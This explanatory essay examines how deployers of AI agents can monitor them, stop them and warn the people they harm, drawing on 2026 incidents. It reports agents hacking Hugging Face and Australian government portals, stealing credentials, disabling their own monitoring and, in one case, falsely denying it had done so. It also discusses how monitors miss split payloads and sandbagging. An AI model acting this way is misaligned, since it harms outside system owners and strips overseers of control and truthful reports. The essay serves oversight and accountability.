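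The researchers estimated that about 10% of eligible traffic from the coding agents went unmonitored between May and July, because the monitor skipped the steps in which software condensed a long history to make room for more. They considered this estimate substantially uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to check it. OpenAI's staff had found the problem themselves and fixed it during the exercise. The two sets of figures cover different periods and kinds of traffic, so they do not show that OpenAI's March statement was false when it was made.

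A monitor's coverage limits its recall. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs it receives but receives only 75% to 94% of all runs, it will catch 68% to 85% of all harmful runs, assuming harm is equally common in the runs it doesn't receive. That assumption may be optimistic, because unusual setups are easy to leave out of a monitoring system and may also have weaker safeguards.

Monitoring gaps can last for months. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed another set that also had access, including an incident from January 2026 that the company found only in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed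 earlier. A deployer can find many such gaps by comparing the number of runs started each day with the number its monitor scored, and should investigate any difference.

Outside reviewers who see more of the evidence may also judge a company's monitoring differently from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. They tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

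METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it made no redactions. The review concerns catastrophes, which are much more severe than an intrusion into somebody's server. Even so, it gives a court or regulator a reason to ask for the underlying examples before accepting a company's published figures.

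### When nearly every alert is false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a deployer's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90 of the harmful runs, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 10,090 alerts, or 0.9%, are real.

In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

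*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. Here the monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, but only one run in 100,000 is harmful. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten real alerts without changing the number of false alarms.

At five minutes per alert, checking the whole batch would take about 840 hours. Reviewers who find fewer than one real case per hundred alerts also learn to expect false alarms. Anthropic had this problem with its model training environments. It reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, and so left flawed environments in use for too long.

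In **triage**, software sorts the alerts before a person sees them. Anthropic's second stage discards 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flags, then summarises the rest so that researchers see the most worrying cases. To test it, staff inserted five transcripts from an exercise into a day's traffic, and the system forwarded four of them. If triage discarded 95% of the false alarms in the example and kept 80% of the real ones, people would receive 72 real alerts and 500 false ones. About one alert in eight would be real, and the review would take less than 50 hours. However, 18 harmful runs that the monitor had caught would never reach a person.

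Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to look for more serious dangers. A company in that position has an alert in its records that nobody read. Whether it should have known of the deletions would depend on whether its filter was reasonable. Anthropic also acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. That would be hard to defend if outsiders' safety depended on the monitor.

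A second monitor helps most when it relies on different evidence from the first. Suppose the deployer adds another monitor with the same recall and false positive rate, and alerts a person only if both flag a run. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 81 harmful runs and raise ten false alarms. But two models that read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor repeated 10% of the first one's false alarms, the pair would raise 1,000. Combining a network rule with a model that reads transcripts is therefore likely to work better than using two similar models.

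The deployer could also alert a person if either monitor flagged a run. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would catch 99 of the 100 harmful runs but double the false alarms to about 20,000. That makes sense when the response is automatic and causes little disruption, such as briefly pausing the agent, but not when a person has to investigate.

**Narrower permissions** reduce both kinds of error because they leave fewer opportunities for harm and fewer runs that need close monitoring. Suppose only 500,000 of the 10 million runs need access to outside systems, and removing it from the others prevents 60 of the 100 harmful runs. The monitor now has to find 40 harmful runs among 500,000. It catches 36, misses four, and raises 500 false alarms.

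**What each arrangement would do with the same 10 million runs**

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Harmful runs nobody hears about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| One monitor with triage | 72 | 500 | 13% | 28 |
| Two monitors that must agree, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% | 19 |
| Two monitors that must agree, overlapping false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7% | 19 |
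| Either of two monitors, independent errors | 99 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Narrower permissions, one monitor | 36 | 500 | 7% | 4 |
| Narrower permissions, one monitor with triage | 29 | 25 | 54% | 11 |

The inputs are invented, but the ranking is informative. Triage and agreement between monitors make alerts more credible but let more harm through. Only narrower permissions improve both columns, and they do so without a better monitor. A deployer that complains about too many false alarms should therefore expect a judge to ask why so many of its agents had access they did not need.

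The problem nearly disappears when misbehaviour is common. In AISI's hacking evaluations, models cheated in roughly one run in ten. Suppose 120 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the example above. It would raise 108 real alerts and about nine false ones. A developer running such an evaluation cannot say that the alerts were nearly all false, though a person would still have to decide which were serious, because most cheating does not harm outsiders.

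### Testing the monitor before relying on it

A deployer cannot estimate a monitor's recall by checking a random sample of the runs it passed. In the example with 10 million runs, one monitor misses ten runs it should have flagged. If staff read 10,000 of the unflagged runs, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of those ten, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the monitor has high recall.

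The better method is to plant known harmful transcripts in ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did, and count how many reach a person. Planting more transcripts gives a more precise estimate. If four out of five reach a person, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. If 90 out of 100 did, the range would narrow to about 82% to 95%. The planted cases should resemble the harm that the particular agent could do, and some should be buried in long runs. Near misses from the deployer's own records are a good source of cases.

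When a deployer tests its monitoring with planted cases, the staff who review alerts should not know which cases are planted, since otherwise the test measures only the software. The deployer should also record how long each planted case took to reach someone who could act on it. These tests can run on stored or simulated transcripts, so nobody has to let an agent attack a real system.

Test results would give courts better evidence than a company's general assurance that it monitored its agents. International law sets no minimum recall for a government to enforce, but a state that has to supervise dangerous evaluations could require companies to submit these results and could repeat some of the tests itself. When a government body runs the agents, as AISI does, the state should do the same testing it would expect of a company.

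### What a deployer can be expected to catch

By December 2026, a deployer has little excuse for missing an outside connection from a test that was supposed to be closed. A fixed rule can detect the connection at once and stop the run. It can do the same when an agent uses a credential it wasn't issued, provided each run has its own credentials. Ordinary security tools can detect network scans and attacks on the deployer's own machines.

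A deployer that uses a second model to monitor a powerful agent should also catch most obvious violations of the task, such as deleting a production database or disabling a security control, if it has told the monitor what the agent may do. Such violations can happen without a hidden motive, and they are usually easy to see in the tool calls. A monitor should normally also find a plan to break the rules when it appears in reasoning that the deployer can read. A single miss would not prove carelessness, because even the better version of Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor missed some cases in most of the company's tests. Missing the same behaviour in run after run would be much harder to explain.

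Expectations of a monitor should be lower when the harm closely resembles authorised work. If an agent has permission to test a client's server and tests a similarly named one by mistake, the commands look the same, and only a precise list of permitted addresses would reveal the error. A monitor may also miss one harmful step in a very long run, or a plan divided among many agents that each do something harmless. IT Brief Australia reported that an OpenAI coding agent once split a forbidden payload into small steps so that none looked obviously problematic. A monitor has a fair chance of noticing this if it sees the full history rather than scoring each command separately.

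Deployers cannot yet be expected to reliably detect when a model is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. Anthropic estimates that its monitoring catches most kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, with the exception of strategic sandbagging, and AISI's transcript readers did poorly at detecting models trained to sandbag. An ordinary customer also cannot be blamed for failing to read a model's internal activity, or reasoning that the developer withholds.

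A monitor's known blind spots still matter when a deployer decides what an agent may do. If a company knows that its monitor misses a third of the harmful steps in long runs, but neither shortens the runs nor restricts the agent, blaming the limits of the technology will be a weak defence.

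## Being able to stop an agent in time

In December 2024, OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of an outage within minutes but could not fix it. They had to remove a faulty service, but the fault had overloaded the control system they needed to do so. OpenAI reports that its detection tools found the problem a few minutes before it affected customers. The outage did not involve AI agents, but a deployer whose agent breaks into a hospital's server could also know about the problem and be unable to stop it.

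### Knowledge without the means to act

In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice required a state that knows of a serious risk to use whatever means it has to try to prevent the harm. A narrow reading of this rule would help a deployer that has no way to stop its agent, because the deployer could say it had used every means it had.

That defence is weak because the deployer chose to start the agent. A driver whose car has no brakes is at fault for setting out, however promptly he notices a pedestrian a hundred metres away. Likewise, a deployer that couldn't shut down its agent was careless to launch it, and the later alert only shows that it knew about the harm it was failing to prevent. The seabed mining rules similarly require a contractor to guarantee in advance that it can obey emergency orders. Those rules apply to states and the companies they sponsor, so for most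 deployers a duty to be able to stop an agent would have to come from negligence law or a statute.

### What has to stop

Ending an agent's own program is rarely enough to stop it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI terminated six pods (groups of running programs) that its models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had set up, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

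| What to stop | How to stop it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Pause or end it, and cancel queued actions and automatic retries | The log shows no new tool calls |
| Copies and sub-agents | End everything the run started, directly or through another agent | No program descended from the run is still active |
| Credentials it received or found | Revoke each one, and replace any signing key it could read | A test login with each credential fails |
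| Accounts and access it created | Delete the accounts and close any connections to the outside | The list of accounts matches the one from before the run |
| Programs it left on other people's systems | Block contact from the deployer's side and ask the owner to remove them | The owner confirms the removal |

Signing keys are easy to miss. OpenAI's agents stole the key that an internal package store used to sign its access tokens. Anyone with that key can make a new administrator token, so revoking old tokens achieves little. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key material among files left by the earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access.

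The last row of the table depends on someone outside OpenAI. The agents had put a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. Even if OpenAI had ended all of its own processes, that program would have kept checking for commands.

A deployer also needs an inventory of what it is running. OpenAI found another little-used version of the research model six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. In an emergency, cutting network access first makes sense because it affects every copy at once, including those nobody has found. Pausing a process is usually better than destroying it, since investigators may need what is in its memory.

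### A time budget

A stop prevents a harm only if

detection + notification + decision + halt < time until the harm

Response time is measured from the first action that a reasonable monitor would flag. Suppose a team takes 10 minutes to detect that action, 30 to notify someone, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to halt the agent, for a total of 80 minutes. Two episodes in OpenAI's timeline for 11 July 2026 (universal time) show what such a team could and could not have prevented.

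At 04:35 an agent uploaded a specially made data file to Hugging Face. Three minutes later a Hugging Face server opened the file and disclosed its internal settings. By 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their shared message board. The team would have halted the agent 51 minutes too late. Even if the team had completed every step in half the time, it would have been 11 minutes late.

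An agent first ran its own command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, and the intrusion then grew for half a day.

| Time since the first command | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 20 minutes | The team with the 80-minute budget would have halted the agents |
| 1 hour 51 minutes | Agents had collected credentials from several servers |
| 4 hours 11 minutes | They extracted a key to the company's private network |
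| About 8 hours | They could list the contents of a server cluster with an administrator's access |
| Under 13 hours | They had administrative and machine-level control in several clusters |

In this case, people had time to think. They could not have undone the morning's theft, but they could have prevented nearly everything in the table. They had less time to act than 13 hours suggests, because the harm was cumulative. If nobody had answered the page for 45 minutes, the team would have lost the first batch of credentials but still saved the private network.

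These figures are for a monitor that reads the run while it is in progress. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor reviewed coding sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. If an agent misbehaved in the first hour of a twelve-hour session, the review could come more than eleven hours later. Stopping an agent can also be slow. After an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, it kept running for hours after a person had begun reviewing the alert.

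No realistic improvement in staffing would have been enough to stop the 29-minute act. A person or an automated system had to decide whether to allow the upload before it happened. The agent could wait for a person's approval, or an automatic check could block the action within seconds, as Anthropic's new monitor for high-risk evaluations does. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the intrusion, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments knowing what had happened.

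The actions to hold are those that do harm quickly or cannot be reversed, such as deletions, payments and any use of a credential the deployer did not issue.

Between these extremes, software can pause the agent as soon as an alert fires and leave a person to decide whether it may resume. The time available then has to cover only detection and the halt. A slow review delays the agent's work, but that is much less harmful than losing somebody else's data.

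### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

The most detailed public benchmark for response times is the plan in the technical report that OpenAI published with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August. Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions now feed a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment.

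OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the best part of the plan because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. Under this rule, the on-call staff who saw no need to stop a test after the security alert of 27 June would have had to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

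| Part of the plan | Position on 26 August 2026 | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| Notification within 30 minutes | In place as a goal | None found |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | In place | Two October incidents did not qualify |
| Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In place as an expectation | None found |
| Monitoring of every workload in which a model has tools | Expanding | In October OpenAI acknowledged a gap for workloads that agents launch |
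| Ending a test automatically if nobody answers the page | Under construction | No public confirmation that it is finished |
| Halting work by workload, agent or evaluation type | Under construction | No public confirmation that it is finished |
| Severity levels and rules on who decides | Under construction | No public confirmation that they are finished |

The first 30 minutes start when the monitor flags the activity, so they don't include the time it takes to detect it. If staff used both periods in full, an hour would pass between alert and pause. That is fast enough for an intrusion like the one on the afternoon of 11 July, but far too slow for the one that morning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time if the people paged had then stopped the test.

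A court should not treat a 30-minute response time as the legal standard, because one company set that target for its own tests after a serious failure and has not published how often it meets it. But other developers running similar tests will find it hard to defend waiting until Monday morning to respond.

### Why the stop cannot depend on the agent

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft also forbids models to try to evade human oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).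 Microsoft was not yet using the principles in training, but it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027.

Such a code complements a response plan. A model that accepts shutdown will cause fewer emergencies, and a deployer could reasonably prefer it. But people most need to stop a model when it is not behaving as its developer intended, and any rule it has learned about accepting shutdown may have failed too.

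An OpenAI disclosure in October 2026 is good evidence for this. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that two agents doing ordinary internal coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One suppressed alerts to people, and the other removed a monitor and falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

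Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that neither incident was rated severe enough to page the security team immediately, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. Their severity ratings seem too low. An agent that disables a monitor may have done little harm so far, but it has removed the first item in the time budget, on which every later item depends.

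OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched new work with monitoring turned off, so the company could still watch the agent but not the work it had launched. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for each category of work, which is a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

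The agent's motive matters for research into the model but has little bearing on the design of the switch that stops the agent. The switch should sit somewhere the agent has no permission to access, such as the network gateway or the service that issues credentials. That separation needs testing, because in July agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

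The deployer can also make the agent stop by default. If credentials expire every ten minutes and the issuing service renews them only while the monitor is reporting, an agent that silences its monitor soon loses its access. Staff should confirm a halt from network and login records, because the agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence, as the false denial in October shows.

### Who may stop an agent, and what a mistake costs

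The person on duty should be able to stop an agent without anyone else's approval, but restarting it should require a second person's agreement. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some hours of work, whereas letting the agent run when it should be stopped may do irreversible harm. The researcher running the experiment should also be able to stop the agent but not veto a stop, since that researcher has the most to lose from one.

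When an agent runs on a model that another company hosts, the two companies have different ways to stop it. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for customers who build on its models, explains that OpenAI's monitoring system reviews agents' work while they continue and can stop some conversations. For some types of request, the system can only send an alert, and it does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces. An action may be complete before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation does not reverse the action. Even an alert that records a successful block does not confirm that execution has ended.

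The customer's software carries out the agent's actions, so if it has already queued ten deletions, cutting off the model may not cancel them. OpenAI therefore tells customers to stop sending further actions, not to retry automatically, and to keep human approval for consequential steps, so a deployer that relies only on the developer to cut off the model is not following these instructions.

A government needs the legal power to order a halt and an official who can use it even at night. If it must first apply to a court and wait a week, it can know about a dangerous test and still be unable to prevent the harm. A state that hosts large hacking evaluations should have an emergency power to halt them, by analogy with the supervision that *Pulp Mills* required of Uruguay. A public body that runs agents itself needs the same off switch as any other deployer.

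The main argument against pausing an agent as soon as an alert fires is that the alert may be false. A pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm the pause would prevent, exceeds the cost of the pause. Suppose pausing a hacking test wastes $2,000 of computing time and a real intrusion would cost outsiders $500,000. The pause is worthwhile if more than 0.4% of alerts are real, so even a monitor whose alerts are false 99 times in 100 justifies it. If the agent could do only $50,000 of harm, the threshold rises to 4%, and a deployer with that monitor should look for better alerts or a cheaper pause. Regularly saving the run's state makes a pause cheaper because the agent can resume where it left off.

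Stopping an agent can itself be dangerous. Stopping one halfway through moving a clinic's appointments to a new system might leave both systems incomplete. The deployer should decide beforehand where such a job can safely halt and who takes over.

Company-wide stops are far more disruptive. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it tested its research systems and extended its monitoring. In an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Sam Altman said OpenAI had also moved a lot of computing power to the new monitoring systems, and a larger training run remained on hold. A deployer that can halt one type of agent or one evaluation will seldom have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything, so the tools that OpenAI was still building in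 August are worth having.

### Drills

A written procedure does not prove that anyone can carry it out. During OpenAI's December 2024 outage, engineers presumably knew how to remove the faulty service but found that they could not reach the controls. A drill would have revealed this only if it had included an overloaded control system, so deployers should sometimes rehearse with the usual tools unavailable.

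Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that before OpenAI restored limited access to a model it had paused, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The updated safeguards caught significantly more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI classed the remaining failures as low severity. Such a replay is close to a drill, but it tests only detection, not whether an engineer would answer an alert at 3 a.m. or whether a halt would reach every running copy of the agent.

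A fuller drill would use a harmless agent on an isolated network. The agent would start a sub-agent, create an account and receive a test credential, then trigger an alert at a time the staff do not expect. The deployer would record when the alert fired, when somebody read it, when that person decided what to do and when the last copy of the agent stopped running. These measurements would replace the guesses in the time budget. Someone would then try the credential and the account to check that neither still works.

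How often to rehearse a shutdown depends on the agent. For a calendar assistant, checking that the provider can disable each new version may be enough. A developer about to run hundreds of agents with their safeguards removed should rehearse before each evaluation, because the network and staff will have changed since the last one. A regulator could attend, or ask for the recorded times.

As with extra monitoring, a company's lawyers may worry that failed drills create evidence against the company. A deployer that fixes the fault and repeats the drill has a good record to show a court, but if it launches the agent anyway, it has actual knowledge that it may be unable to stop the agent.

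## Warning those an agent has harmed

Stopping an agent does not help the people whose systems it has already entered. They may need to repair a flaw or replace stolen passwords, and often they do not know they need to. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the break-in. To judge that delay, a court would have to separate the time OpenAI took to discover the break-in from the time it then took to tell anyone.

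### When discovery creates a duty to warn

Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case because it knew of the mines and did not warn the ships. The International Law Commission included a similar duty in its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. If a hazardous activity causes an emergency, the state where the activity takes place must notify any state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" it has. It must also pass on all available relevant information, so incomplete information is no reason to wait. Another article requires states to prepare contingency plans.

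States adopted the same approach for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. A 1986 convention requires a state to report an accident's nature, time and place at once and to supply further details as it learns them.

The Commission's articles apply to AI agents only by analogy, and they require an emergency. An intrusion that has ended may not count as an emergency, particularly if the agent read only harmless files. But if the agent found a flaw that lets anyone run commands on a government server, the danger lasts until somebody fixes the flaw.

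For companies, the nearest equivalent is in negligence law. American courts have long held that someone whose act creates a danger, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent harm once they realise, or should realise, that the danger exists. The traditional rule concerns physical harm, so a judge would have to extend it to cover harm to a server.

### Reporting laws that miss most intrusions

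*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, compares the deadlines that legislators have set for AI developers.

| Law | Deadline | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Almost certainly not |
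| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Not yet in force, and they use essentially California's definition |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Doubtful |

The deadlines are fairly short, but few incidents trigger them. California's law applies to a "critical safety incident", which includes death or bodily injury after a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals it. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An agent that copies files from a statistics portal causes neither kind of harm.

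An incident can also qualify if a model materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The OpenAI agent that removed a monitor and then denied doing so is closer to this category, but it would be hard to show that one coding agent had materially increased that risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

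The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. The European Commission says cybersecurity breaches can count, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. A voluntary code of practice under the Act is more specific, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

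These laws also direct reports to public authorities, so a company could meet every deadline in the table without telling the owner of the computer its agent entered. Because the deadlines generally run from discovery, a company could also avoid missing them by never reviewing its logs.

### The breach at the Medicare portal

The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, and they are the best record of who knew what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes their contents and gives times in Australian eastern time.

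OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics, had difficulty finding them, and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

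The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

| Australian time | Event | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
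| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, and a report reaches the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
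| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Some accounts, including Albanese's, date the entry to 18 June, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports. It was still 18 June in California when the agent got in.

OpenAI changed its account of what the agent took. In the September email, it told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, quoted by Gibson, OpenAI said the agent had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. It still maintained that the agent had not accessed individual patient records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026)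 reports that the Australian government also had no evidence at that stage that the agent had reached personal information or the agency's wider network.

The correction matters because an owner who believes that nobody took any credentials has less reason to replace them.

OpenAI's review found activity at other Australian public bodies too:

- **New South Wales crime statistics bureau.** A model used the credentials that a public mapping tool gives to every visitor's browser, and received configuration details and job logs. It did not obtain individuals' crime records.
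- **Victorian Department of Health.** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.** The agents' attempts to bypass access controls failed, and what they downloaded appears to have been public.
- **New South Wales parks service.** A model gathered summary fire statistics that were not publicly available. State officials believe this happened in June, but OpenAI told them only on 1 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

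By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about its agents' behaviour, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

### Eight weeks unnoticed

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. An alarm on outside connections would not have helped, because the agent's job was to search the internet. A second model reading the agent's actions would have had a much better chance of catching the breach, since answering a question about skin medicines does not involve running commands on a government server. The agent's failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare were an earlier sign, and if software had paused the agent there, the agent would never have reached the Medicare portal.

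OpenAI was already using such a monitor on its internal coding agents. OpenAI could answer that it was running an enormous number of research tasks, which seemed much less dangerous than hacking tests. That would be a fair reason to monitor less intensively, but a poor reason to leave an experimental model with weaker safeguards on the live internet without a monitor that could catch such a breach. OpenAI therefore probably had constructive knowledge of the Medicare breach by 20 June.

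The other Australian cases are less clear. An agent that uses a public tool's own credentials looks much like an ordinary visitor, so a reasonable monitor might have missed what happened at the crime statistics bureau. A court would have to consider each website separately when deciding what OpenAI should have known.

OpenAI learned of the breach through a retrospective review that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data, which shows how much harder it is to review runs afterward than to monitor them as they happen.

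A search like this gives a company actual knowledge of old events, and the time for warning about each event runs from the day the company discovers it. A company that waits until the search is finished before warning anyone will have known about its earliest findings for weeks. It should therefore search first for runs that could have left somebody exposed, such as those in which an agent used a password it was not given or ran commands on an outsider's machine.

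A developer whose agents have broken into one company should also check whether they have already broken into others. OpenAI did this and had documented the Medicare breach about a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, which is reasonably quick given the volume of data. But a first search can miss things, as the later discovery at the parks service suggests, so a search that finds no other breaches does not establish that there were none.

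OpenAI deserves some credit for the search that found the breach. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. To encourage such searches, lawmakers could penalise a company more heavily for failing to warn than for an intrusion it finds and reports.

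### A month of investigation

After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. He added that it had since learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

OpenAI had some reason to check before sending a warning. It had to confirm that the transcript showed a real intrusion and not an unusual use of a public feature, and it had to identify the server's owner. A company that sends hundreds of careless warnings wastes security teams' time, and those teams may then ignore a serious one.

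These checks might justify a delay of a few days, but not a month. OpenAI's own record of the run showed the most urgent fact, which was that strangers could run commands on the server. OpenAI did not need to know everything the agent had read before telling the agency to fix the flaw. Once Services Australia's staff saw the email, they confirmed the flaw in about four days, including a weekend.

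Even with the extra time, OpenAI sent an inaccurate notice, telling the agency that it had no evidence of access to credentials. An earlier message that the company had not yet checked would have been more useful.

OpenAI might compare itself to a security researcher who finds a flaw in somebody's software. By custom, such researchers often wait 90 days before they publish, but they tell the owner at the start so that the owner can use that time to repair the flaw. OpenAI's agent had also used the flaw to enter the server and take files, so the company was reporting its own intrusion.

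OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) that the company admitted it should have notified the Australian government in the days after the discovery. A court would not have to treat these statements as conclusive, but they would make it difficult for the company to argue later that a month's delay was reasonable.

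### An email to the tip line

OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that staff checked the inbox only once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., mid-morning in San Francisco, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

A company that knows its own agent has been inside a government server should do more than use a tip line, though that is a sensible first step for someone who knows nobody at the agency. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works day and night, so OpenAI could have reached someone by phone within minutes. It could also have contacted the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which takes reports at any hour. It should at least have noticed that nobody had replied and tried again.

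Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it notified Australia was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, though it considered the company's later cooperation constructive.

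Not all of the delay was OpenAI's fault. The agency's staff started sorting the report on a Friday afternoon but did not start validating the flaw until Monday. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about eight days after the agency's staff had found the email. The review concluded that the government's procedures, which were designed and tested for malicious attacks, were not suited to identifying an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

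It seems fair to hold OpenAI responsible for the 36 hours and the government for most of the delay that followed. The delay within government also affected safety less, because the agency's security team was already working on the flaw.

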